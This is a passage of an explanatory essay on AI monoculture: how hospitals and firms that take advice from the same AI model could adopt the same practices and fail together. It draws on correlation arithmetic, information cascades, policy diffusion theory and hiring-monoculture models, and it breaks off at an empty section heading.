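# When many organizations take advice from the same AI: shared practices and correlated failure

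## How shared advice could make organizations fail together

When many organizations take advice from the same AI model, they may adopt similar practices and so can fail at the same time. Suppose 100 hospitals each ask the same model for a triage rule, a procedure for deciding which patients to treat first when beds or staff run short. The model recommends much the same rule to all of them, which ranks patients mainly by how hard they are breathing. For several years this works better than what the hospitals used before. Then a virus arrives whose sickest patients breathe almost normally for the first two days, and all 100 hospitals give those patients low priority in the same week.

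Here, a practice means any policy, procedure or strategy that an organization can adopt, such as a triage rule or a school's teaching method. An AI adviser is an AI model that organizations ask which practice to adopt. Homogenization means that organizations' practices become more alike. A common shock is a change or event that hits every organization using the same practice, such as the virus in the example. The result is correlated failure, meaning that failures occur together more often than if each organization failed independently.

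Homogenization and correlated failure can each occur without the other. Hospitals that share a rule may still fail for unrelated reasons, such as a misread chart in one and a broken monitor in another. An earthquake can close several hospitals that have no practices in common. A rule may also have poor local fit, meaning that it works badly in a particular hospital given everything else that hospital does. Poor local fit adds failures, but they tend not to happen together.

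"More often than they would if each failed independently" also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether AI models agree too much depends on how much agreement the analyst expected, and on which models and questions the analyst included. Many models miss the same question simply because it is hard. Similarly, hospitals do worse in January whatever triage rule they use. An analyst who assumed their failures were as unrelated as coin flips would wrongly attribute the effects of winter to a shared triage rule. The fair comparison is with hospitals that went through the same winter under different rules.

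### Shared practices, shared suppliers and shared decision-makers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to check 2,232 US hospitals for disruptions and detected them at 759, or 34%. Most hospital services recovered within six hours.

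Those hospitals failed together because one supplier's product stopped working. Staff could see the failure at once, and the same repair worked everywhere, although technicians had to apply it machine by machine. A flawed triage rule from an AI adviser would be harder to notice, because nothing visibly stops working when it ranks the wrong patients first. The rule would also stay in force even if the adviser went offline for a month, because each hospital would have written it into its own procedures.

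In other settings, one vendor's models make individual decisions inside many organizations. Hiring software is a well-known example. This reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm is usually called algorithmic monoculture, as opposed to a polyculture, in which they rely on several different ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) interviewed researchers who had examined 4 million job applications that a single vendor had screened for a range of employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, a rate very different from what independent decisions would produce.

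In the hiring case, the harm falls on a person whom every firm rejects. When an organization takes advice from an AI, its staff still make the decisions, but they follow a rule they got from the model, and the organization itself fails if the rule is bad. One reply to the worry about rejected applicants therefore doesn't apply here. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs does not depend on the algorithm, so a shared one changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. Nothing comparable limits how many hospitals a bad triage rule can hurt. Hedden and Raghavan also warn against settling the matter by analogy with farming, where a field planted with one crop can lose everything to one pest, so it is safer to start with the arithmetic.

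### The arithmetic of joint failure

Let each of n organizations have a probability p of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is np, however the failures are connected. What the connection changes is the spread around that number. Write r for the correlation between any two organizations' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or survive together. Each organization adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), which gives

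variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

For the 100 hospitals, if p is 0.05, the expected number of failures is 5. If the hospitals fail independently, the standard deviation is about 2.2. In most years between three and seven hospitals fail, and the chance of 20 or more failures is about one in ten million. If r is 0.3, the expected number is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 12.1. Because the count cannot go below zero, a spread that wide must come from many years with few failures and a few years with very many. The formula multiplies r by n − 1, so even a weak correlation matters in a large group. With 100 hospitals, an r of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance.

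At the extreme, all 100 organizations fail or survive together. Each year there is a 95% chance that none fails and a 5% chance that all 100 do, which averages to 5 failures a year.

Between the extremes, the correlation does not determine how likely it is that every hospital fails. Suppose that in 30% of years either all the hospitals fail or none do, and that in the other years they fail independently. Then r is 0.3, and the chance that all 100 fail is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. Suppose instead that all the hospitals have the same failure rate in any given year, and that each year's rate is drawn from a smooth distribution (a beta distribution). With the same p and r, the chance that all 100 fail is about one in 190,000. Data only on how often pairs of hospitals fail together could not distinguish these two cases.

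Even a little variety makes total failure much less likely. Suppose the hospitals split evenly among four rules, and each rule has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of failing all its users at once. The standard deviation of the number of failures is still 10.9, so bad years are still very bad. But all 100 hospitals fail only if all four rules do, and the chance of that is 0.05 to the fourth power, or one in 160,000.

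### When fewer failures are worse

An AI adviser may well recommend a better rule than most hospitals would have found alone. Suppose its advice cuts each hospital's chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.03, but because every hospital now uses the same rule, if one fails, they all fail.

| | Separate practices, p = 0.05, independent failures | One better practice, p = 0.03, fully common failure |
|---|---|---|
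| Expected number of failures | 5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| Chance that no hospital fails | 0.6% | 97% |
| Chance that 20 or more fail | about 1 in 10 million | 3% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | about 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 3% |
| Average of the squared number of failures | about 30 | 300 |

Each hospital lowers its own risk by using the shared rule. A health ministry that cares only about the average number of failures would also prefer the shared rule, and it would be right to if each failure does the same damage regardless of what happens elsewhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for firms that use learned decision rules, separating each model's error rate from the probability that all the models fail on the same person. In its setting, rerunning the same algorithm on the same data does little to lower that probability, and lowering it further takes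 more data.

The ranking reverses when losses grow sufficiently faster than the number of hospitals failing. If the loss is proportional to the square of that number, the shared rule is about ten times worse (last row of the table). Less steep growth can also reverse the ranking, because the two arrangements are about equal when losses rise as roughly the 1.2th power of the number failing, which is only slightly faster than proportional growth.

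Data from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that some real losses grow faster than the strain on a system. French, Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, fitted a statistical model to a year of US figures. It predicted 12,000 additional excess deaths nationally two weeks after intensive care units became 75% full, and 80,000 once they passed 100%. Between those two levels, occupancy rises by a third and predicted deaths rise more than sixfold. French and colleagues caution that full intensive care units are a marker of wider trouble, not a direct cause of the deaths. The pattern is also not universal. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, which covers hospitals in Alberta and Ontario, links surges to higher mortality among COVID-19 patients but finds no such link for patients with any of five other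 conditions.

Total failure is also worse because no neighboring organizations are left to help. In May 2021 a ransomware attack crippled four hospitals in San Diego County for about four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) followed two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35.2%, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled, but suspected stroke patients waited no longer for a brain scan than before. Pham and colleagues, whose study of the same attack appears in the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, looked at patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At neighboring hospitals, these patients' rate of survival with a good neurological outcome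 fell from 40% to 4.5%. The attack had nothing to do with shared practices, but the two studies give a rough measure of the harm from losing a few hospitals while the rest stay open. No similar study can measure the harm from losing all of them.

Organizations also learn from their neighbors. If 60 hospitals use the AI adviser's rule and 40 use something else, doctors who see deaths rise at the 60 have reason to suspect the rule, and they can copy a working alternative from the other 40. If all 100 use the rule, doctors have no other hospitals to compare with, and the extra deaths appear to be caused by the virus.

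### Five links between advice and harm

Shared advice leads to correlated failure only if five things hold:

1. The advice is similar across the organizations that ask for it.
2. The organizations follow it.
3. Their practices converge as a result.
4. The shared practice has a weakness that a common shock exposes.
5. Local correction comes too late.

The chain can break at any of these points. An adviser that learned enough about each hospital might recommend one rule to a rural clinic and a different one to a trauma center. But using several AI models doesn't add variety if they all recommend the same thing. Managers may ask for advice and then ignore it. They may also adopt a rule mainly because other hospitals have, as in an information cascade, where people rationally set aside their own evidence and follow those who chose earlier. A few hospitals that follow the adviser could then lead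 many others to adopt its rule without ever consulting it.

Organizations can also follow the same advice without becoming more alike. Hospitals that already share a rule grow no more similar when an AI adviser recommends it, and hospitals that start from the same recommendation may each change it until little of the original is left.

Triage rules have already shown the kind of weakness that the fourth link requires, with no AI adviser involved. A European working group developed the SOFA score in 1994 to describe organ failure in intensive care patients with sepsis. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports that, during the pandemic, 20 of the 26 ventilator-rationing policies in one survey used the score, although it predicted death in COVID-19 patients less well than age alone did. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure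 Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive care patients and found that the score overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, which could push them down the queue for scarce treatment. In 2025, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, still called the scores in current triage protocols "biased and inaccurate". Any hospital that adopted such a policy took on the same flaws. The survey counted only written policies, however, so it does not show how many patients lost treatment because of them.

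How quickly staff can correct a failure depends on how soon it becomes visible and how free they are to act on it. A nurse who notices that the new patients collapse on the third day can override the rule that afternoon, if the hospital allows it. A hospital that waits for mortality statistics will take much longer. French and colleagues list the delay between a death and its completed certificate among the limits of their data.

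All five links have to hold, so we can be highly confident in each one but only modestly confident in the whole chain. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Each link therefore also needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment in which a model gives 100 askers the same answer tests only the first link.

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Most of those users are presumably individuals. The closest figure for how many organizations could be taking advice from the same AI is an earlier one from OpenAI of more than two million businesses, reported in CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Hospitals are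 among the potential customers. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) gathers the reactions of five health-system leaders to a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a widely used patient-record system.

These figures measure how widely the AI is used, not whether users follow its advice. A manager counts as a user whether they adopt the triage rule they asked for, discard it, or only wanted help with an email.

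## Theory of how practices spread: learning, emulation and cascades

Organizations copied one another long before AI models could advise them. Hospitals borrow each other's rules, and governments borrow each other's laws. This process, in which one organization's choices affect what others adopt, is called policy diffusion. Theories of diffusion apply mainly to the third link in the chain, the convergence of practices. They also describe the kinds of influence that an AI adviser would add to or replace.

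Organizations can become alike without influencing one another. If the world price of oil doubles, many governments may cut fuel subsidies in the same year because the subsidies now cost each of them more. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) therefore treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, which researchers must rule out before they claim diffusion. They wanted to explain why so many countries moved toward free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000. A few countries moved first, many followed quickly, and then the trend leveled off, forming the S-shaped curve that researchers associate with diffusion.

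### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms, and each should leave a different trace in data on who adopted what, and when.

Learning means adopting a practice because evidence from elsewhere suggests that it works. For example, a government might sell its state-owned firms after seeing that countries that sold theirs grew faster. If governments are learning, then the more privatizers outperform other countries, the more countries should privatize afterward. Governments can still learn the wrong lesson. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Lee and Strang of cuts in public employment among rich countries, which found that governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that a larger public sector did.

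Emulation means adopting a practice because respected or similar organizations have it, whatever its results. Many developing countries ratified international treaties that guarantee welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Adoption on paper without any change in behavior is therefore one sign of emulation. Another is that countries follow others that share their language, religion or professional networks, even after researchers account for results, rivalry and outside pressure.

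Under competition, a government adopts a policy because it would otherwise lose business to rivals that already have it. Developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal protection, once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. To detect competition, researchers have to identify each country's rivals, such as those that sell similar goods to the same buyers, and check whether it follows them, rather than just show that it trades a lot.

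Coercion occurs when a powerful actor changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose, as when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends money on condition that a government changes its policies. To attribute a policy's spread to coercion, researchers need to show that the IMF favored the policy and that the adopters depended heavily on its loans. Even that may not be enough, since some governments may take a loan because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

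*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organizations in the same field similar, a process they called institutional isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from governments, funders and others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy organizations that seem successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members receive similar training and bring the same idea of good practice to each employer. A hospital might therefore use the SOFA score to ration ventilators, regardless of how well the score predicts death, because its state requires it, because a famous teaching hospital uses it, or because its intensive care doctors all learned it in training.

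Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, call the usual four mechanisms (learning, competition, coercion and emulation) a "patchy set". The first three mostly rest on the assumption that governments calculate their interests, so emulation has to cover everything that depends on shared ideas of what is appropriate. Only coercion describes relations between unequal parties. The mechanisms are also hard to tell apart in data. Neighboring countries may copy each other because they exchange information, compete for the same investors or share a culture, so a finding that policies spread between neighbors fits several mechanisms. Blatter and colleagues propose four replacement types defined by motive: interests, rights, ideology and recognition.

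Their complaint about unequal parties matters for AI advice. An adviser that thousands of hospitals consult has far more influence than any one hospital, yet it threatens nobody and offers no loans. The closest category in the older scheme is a soft form of coercion, which for Simmons and colleagues includes influence through control of information or expertise. But the term fits poorly when a hospital manager asks for advice and likes the answer.

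### An information cascade, hospital by hospital

Copying can go wrong even when nobody cares about prestige or applies pressure. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this with 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better, and each person has one private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first tip, sees that it cancels their own, and falls back on the slight initial preference for A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, so they reason the same way, and all 100 end up in A.

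*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such mistakes happen. To apply its model to hospitals, suppose that a new triage rule is equally likely to be better or worse than the current one. Each hospital runs a small private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The hospitals decide in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the trial results behind them. A hospital whose evidence is balanced flips a coin. Suppose also that the new rule is in fact better.

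The first hospital has only its own trial, so it follows that result. The second hospital can work out from the first's choice what the first trial showed. If its own trial agrees, it makes the same choice, and if its own trial disagrees, the two results cancel out and it flips a coin.

| First trial | Second trial | Probability | What the two hospitals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | Favorable | 0.49 | Both adopt |
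| Favorable | Unfavorable | 0.21 | Both adopt (0.105) or they split (0.105) |
| Unfavorable | Favorable | 0.21 | Both reject (0.105) or they split (0.105) |
| Unfavorable | Unfavorable | 0.09 | Both reject |

If the first two hospitals adopted, the third knows that the first trial was favorable and that the second probably was. Together these outweigh a single unfavorable trial of its own, so it adopts regardless of its own result. The fourth hospital therefore learns nothing new from the third's decision. It is in the same position and also adopts, as does every hospital after it, in what is called an information cascade. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If one of the first two adopts and the other rejects, their evidence cancels out and the third decides as if it were the first.

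After two hospitals, the probability of a correct cascade is 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595, the probability of a wrong one is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, and the probability that no cascade has started is 0.21. If none has started, the next two hospitals are in the same position as the first two. The chance that no cascade has started after ten hospitals is therefore only about 0.04%, and the eventual chance of a wrong one is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. A hospital that ignored the others and trusted its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others lowers the chance of error by only about five percentage points.

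If 100 hospitals published their trial results and followed the majority of results, they would choose wrongly less than once in 10,000 times. Instead, nearly all of that evidence stays hidden, because each hospital in the cascade makes the same choice whatever its own trial showed. Banerjee calls this a herd externality, because ignoring private evidence is sensible for the person who does it but deprives everyone later in line of that evidence. The group might even agree in advance to stop the first few choosers from seeing each other's choices.

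The cascade also makes the hospitals' errors correlated. If 100 hospitals each rely on their own trial, about 30 choose the worse rule, and the chance that all of them do is negligible. If they decide in sequence, the expected number falls to about 25, but there is a 19.5% chance that all 100 choose the worse rule. These correlated errors become correlated failures only if the worse rule fails for its users at the same time.

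Several assumptions make this outcome so stark: the hospitals see each other's choices but never the results, the same rule is best for all of them whatever their local conditions, and each must adopt the rule whole or not at all. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that cascades do not occur when each person's action always responds at least slightly to their private evidence. For example, if every hospital could set its own oxygen threshold for priority treatment, a hospital with a discouraging trial might set it a little lower, and the others could learn from that.

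### Why cascades break easily

A cascade that 100 hospitals have joined rests on no more evidence than one that has just begun. Suppose the first two hospitals rejected the rule and every hospital since has done the same. The probability that the first two both reject is 0.595 if the rule is worse and 0.195 if it is better, so before considering its own trial, the third hospital can be about 75% confident that rejecting is right. The hundredth hospital can be no more confident, because the 97 rejections in between added no information. If its own trial was favorable, its confidence drops to about 57%, so it still rejects the rule.

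Then a health agency publishes one favorable trial that is no more accurate than each hospital's own. A hospital whose own trial was also favorable now puts the chance that the rule is better at about 64%, so it adopts the rule. A hospital with an unfavorable trial still rejects it. Each hospital's decision again depends on its own trial, so later hospitals can learn from it.

A little public evidence can therefore make a correct cascade substantially more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade when each private signal is right 75% of the time. It is 81% with no public signals, 86% with an average of one along the way, and 98% with an average of ten.

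The same fragility can make organizations change course too readily. In one example in the 2021 review, the right choice has a 5% chance of changing after the first 100 people have chosen. Common behavior then reverses more than 9% of the time, because the mere possibility of a change leads people to rely again on their own imperfect evidence. Real reversals may have different causes. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe farmers in one New Mexico village who adopted a high-yielding hybrid corn and then dropped it because they decided it tasted worse.

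### Success stories and management fads

Managers see how some practices turn out elsewhere, but they hear most about the successes. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models what happens when firms that believe they are failing copy their most successful peers, a process the paper calls adaptive emulation. In the simulations, many firms adopt the same innovation in waves, even when it is worthless.

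To see why this can happen, suppose that 20 of 100 firms use a worthless practice and that profits depend entirely on luck. The most profitable firm then has a 20% chance of using it. If 60 firms use the practice, the chance is 60%. The more popular the practice is, the more often the most profitable firm uses it, which attracts more imitators. But its users have as many bad years as other firms. After a bad year, they look for a new firm to copy and may replace the practice with whatever that year's most profitable firm does.

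Strang and Macy found that fads were most robust when innovations helped modestly. This may be because a modest benefit puts users at the top somewhat more often but is too small to prevent disappointing years.

Such stories do seem to sway people. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports experimental evidence that true but selectively chosen information can strongly change what people believe and decide. Strang and Still (2004), in *In search of the Èlite*, drew on accounts from managers in benchmarking teams, which compare their own firm's methods with other firms' methods. The managers were trying to solve real performance problems and relied heavily on success stories, as the model assumes. They also paid close attention to prestigious firms, so they mixed learning with emulation.

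How much variety in practices survives depends partly on whether the same firm stays in the lead. In a simple simulation by Fang and Denrell (2021), *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, firms copy the current leader. When firms start out about equally good, the lead keeps changing hands and imitators see a range of practices, but when one firm starts ahead and stays there, the others mostly copy that firm.

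Harmful practices can survive this process too. *How bad practice prevails* proposes three conditions that together are sufficient: the practice is associated with success, cause and effect are hard to determine, and the practice spreads quickly relative to the harm it does to the firms that use it. Useful practices can also spread too far. Brahm, Loch and Poblete (2025), in *Overshooting of (Useful) Cultural Practices*, discuss process-management methods such as Six Sigma, which tend to raise productivity in manufacturing but backfire in research and development. In their model, people adopt a practice partly for the status it brings, so it keeps spreading after it stops being useful. This problem would arise even if every success story about manufacturing were true, because the practice doesn't suit every setting it spreads to.

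### Putting an AI adviser in place of visible peers

None of the classic models includes an AI adviser, so applying them to one is an inference from theory. Whether real AI advisers behave as the theory implies still needs to be tested.

**Learning.** An adviser could remove the cause of a wrong cascade if it had access to every hospital's trial results and outcomes. In the model above, it would base its recommendation on the results of 100 trials, whereas the third hospital had to guess the results of two. The chance of choosing the worse rule would fall from about 25% to less than one in 10,000. The adviser could also count the failures that success stories leave out.

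This benefit depends on hospitals sharing their evidence. A model that has access only to published text and what the manager types into it cannot use unpublished trials. Pooling also protects only against dangers the evidence covers, and trials that ended before the new virus arrived would not cover it.

An adviser only slightly better informed than its users could do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public information can reduce average accuracy if it is just good enough to make people disregard their own. Suppose the adviser is right 71% of the time, each hospital's trial is still right 70% of the time, and the hospitals know both figures. Each hospital does best to follow the adviser even when its own trial disagrees. All of them are then wrong together 29% of the time, compared with about 25% in the ordinary cascade. The adviser must be right more than about 75% of the time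 here for the hospitals to do better by consulting it than by watching one another. Since they all follow it, their decisions reveal nothing that could improve its next recommendation. Models of exploration, in which someone has to try an uncertain option so that others can learn about it, address this problem.

**Emulation.** An adviser may instead repeat what organizations have widely adopted or written about. Suppose that two hospitals mistakenly rejected the better rule, 98 others followed, and all 100 posted their policies online. A model trained on those 100 matching policies recommends rejecting the rule, which passes the cascade on to the hospitals it advises.

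*A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen et al., 2020) finds in simulations that under some conditions imitating common practices tends to spread bad ones. An AI adviser can also hide how little evidence there is. A hospital that watched the original sequence could reason that only the first two decisions carried information, but a manager who gets a fluent recommendation can't see the sequence. The manager may then notice that most hospitals agree with the adviser and treat this as independent confirmation, when both the advice and the agreement come from the same two trials. Asking a second model trained on the same documents would make matters worse, because it would look like a third source.

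*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI-written text in institutions, describes a related problem it calls the "laundering of provenance", in which people become less vigilant when they can't tell where a statement came from. It cites estimates that, by late 2024, AI had helped write up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases. If hospitals also use AI to write their published policies, a later model could treat an earlier model's advice as evidence of hospitals' independent judgment.

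Such an adviser would also change how easily a cascade breaks. Among hospitals that understand their situation, one new public trial is enough to break one. An adviser that weighs that trial against 100 older policy documents may not change its recommendation, and one whose training data ended before the trial came out may have no information about it. But an adviser that does use the new evidence can correct every user at once, including small clinics that would never have read the trial, though any mistake in the correction would reach them just as quickly.

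**Norms and legitimacy.** In DiMaggio and Powell's account, normative pressure spreads practices through people with similar professional training. An AI adviser trained on a profession's textbooks and guidelines could extend that pressure to organizations that employ nobody from the profession. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2009) argues that organizations watch their peers when an innovation's legitimacy is in doubt, but adopt it without looking at them when it is legitimate enough. If managers come to regard an AI recommendation as legitimate in itself, they may stop waiting to see what other organizations do.

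Adoption might then jump suddenly instead of following the usual S-shaped curve, and hospitals would not follow their neighbors or rivals in any visible order. A researcher who looked only for influence between peers could mistake this for independent choice. A better test would be to check whether practices change among an adviser's users, but not among similar non-users, soon after a new version of the model starts recommending something different.

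Competition can strengthen or weaken the effect of shared advice. A government that fears losing investors has reason to match its rivals' tax cuts, so if the same adviser recommends cuts to all of them, competition will reinforce the advice. Other practices lose value as more people use them. If an adviser tells every restaurant in a town to open a late-night delivery service, the tenth to do so will find few customers left. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a long run of adoptions can lower the payoff so much that the next person decides not to adopt. Firms that realize their rivals are getting the same advice may therefore choose to do something else. Hospitals have less reason to, because a triage rule usually works no worse when other hospitals use it too.

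**Coercion.** The adviser can't compel anyone, but organizations with power over its users can. An insurer might require hospitals to justify any departure from an AI-recommended rule. Hospitals would then have a reason to follow the rule even when their own evidence was against it, and their decisions would again hide that evidence.

Management consultants are probably the closest older equivalent of an AI adviser. *Coevolution in management fashion* (Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, 2014) simulated firms and consultants who both copy their highest-performing peers. Fads arose reliably when a firm's results depended strongly on which consultant it chose. Once a practice became popular, low-quality consultants crowded into the market and undermined it, while high-quality ones left for less crowded niches and started the next fad there. This turnover requires many consultants who can move. If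 most organizations consult the same few AI models, there may be no adviser to move to a neglected niche, and a mediocre practice could last longer than a fad would.

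## Models of many decision-makers using one algorithm

In an information cascade, hospitals go wrong because they cannot see each other's evidence. Other models describe many decision-makers using one algorithm. They assume the first two links of the chain, that everyone who uses the algorithm gets the same answer and acts on it. They then show whether the group does better or worse as a result. Most of these models are about hiring, which differs from choosing a practice in ways that change some of the conclusions.

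### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a common shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm, and if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

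As a simplified example, suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the candidate is ranked too low for either firm to hire. The two firms' human evaluators make their mistakes independently. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

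| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

If both firms use their own evaluators, the chance that at least one of them spots the candidate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, so each firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring the candidate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm cannot catch what the first one missed, so the chance that either spots the candidate falls to 70%. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance falls to 35%. Together, the firms would do best if only one of them used the algorithm, which would give an 85% chance that one of them hires the candidate, but the other firm would then want to switch too.

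Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either ranking must be better, on average, than the person in second place. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others don't. In one of those that don't, sharing a ranking makes no difference, while in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

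The calculated losses are small. In one case with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The trap also requires an algorithm only slightly better than the evaluators. In the example above, the algorithm's accuracy must be between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, the firms would not both adopt the algorithm, and above it, they gain by sharing.

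The trap disappears if the firms are looking for a good practice instead of a good employee, because both can adopt the same practice. Each firm has a 70% chance of finding a good practice with the algorithm and a 50% chance without it, so sharing the algorithm is better on average. But it also raises the chance that neither finds one from 25% to 30%. With 100 firms, the chance that none finds one would still be 30% if they all used the algorithm, and practically zero if they searched independently.

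### Who goes without a job

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the comparison to many firms. Each candidate has a true value, which firms can only estimate. Under monoculture, all the firms share one estimate of each candidate, and under polyculture, each firm makes its own. Every firm ends up with the same minimum estimate for hiring, so under polyculture a candidate gets a job if at least one firm's estimate of them is above that minimum.

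If very large errors are rare enough, polyculture comes close to hiring only the best candidates as the number of firms grows, however inaccurate each firm is. This is because a candidate's highest score across the firms separates strong candidates from weak ones. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that when very large errors are more common, the highest score can mostly reflect luck. With enough firms, polyculture then does no better than hiring at random.

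Monoculture benefits the people who are hired. A candidate who scores well at one firm scores well at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favorite firm.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply to worries about exclusion starts from the fixed number of jobs. They add that under a shared algorithm, rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all, because the first firm's runner-up is the next firm's top choice. They also examine the more specific worry that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A shared algorithm leaves a group of ten without jobs if it ranks them in the bottom ten, and 90 separate algorithms seem much less likely to all do the same. But under polyculture, people can miss out without ranking last. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second may get no job if each firm has a different first choice.

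Whether monoculture or polyculture is riskier for a group therefore depends on the biases of the available algorithms. If every algorithm puts some group or other at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group. If none does, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but polyculture still might. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either case is more realistic.

Their reply has limits even in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) stresses that a person's employment depends on the combined decisions of many employers, so a shared vendor may keep some people out of work even if the number of jobs is fixed. Firms with the same ranking may also all interview the same few people, so that some fail to hire anyone. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) suggests that a hiring platform could reduce this crowding by telling each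 firm how many others are interviewing an applicant.

### A limit on the damage

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that market forces limit the harm. If a firm's rivals all overlook the same good candidates, the firm can profit by finding information of its own. They rely here on *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026). (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.) The price of anarchy is the total value of the people hired under the best possible arrangement, divided by the total under the worst arrangement that no firm has a reason to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this ratio is at most two, however many firms and sources of advice there are. In the example of the outstanding candidate, it is 85/70, or about 1.2.

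The proof considers the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement, and has two cases:

- In the bad arrangement, firms that choose earlier may already have taken people who account for at least half of that value. The bad arrangement then achieves at least half of the best total.
- Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when the firm that would have hired each person takes its turn. Firms could then expect to gain at least that much in total if each, acting alone, switched to the source of advice it would have used in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least that well.

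The bound assumes that no hire is worse than an empty post, that the sources of advice err independently, and that each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If rankings can violate the last assumption without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Hedden and Raghavan call the possible harm modest, but a ratio of two would mean losing half the value. The bound covers only expected totals, so it does not limit how often all the firms fail at once.

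The argument from market forces holds only if decision-makers respond to incentives to be different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which people and language models played coordination games. When the payoffs rewarded players for choosing differently from each other, the people did so, but the models' choices stayed as similar as before. For many practices, such as triage rules, there is no such incentive.

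### Combining the algorithms

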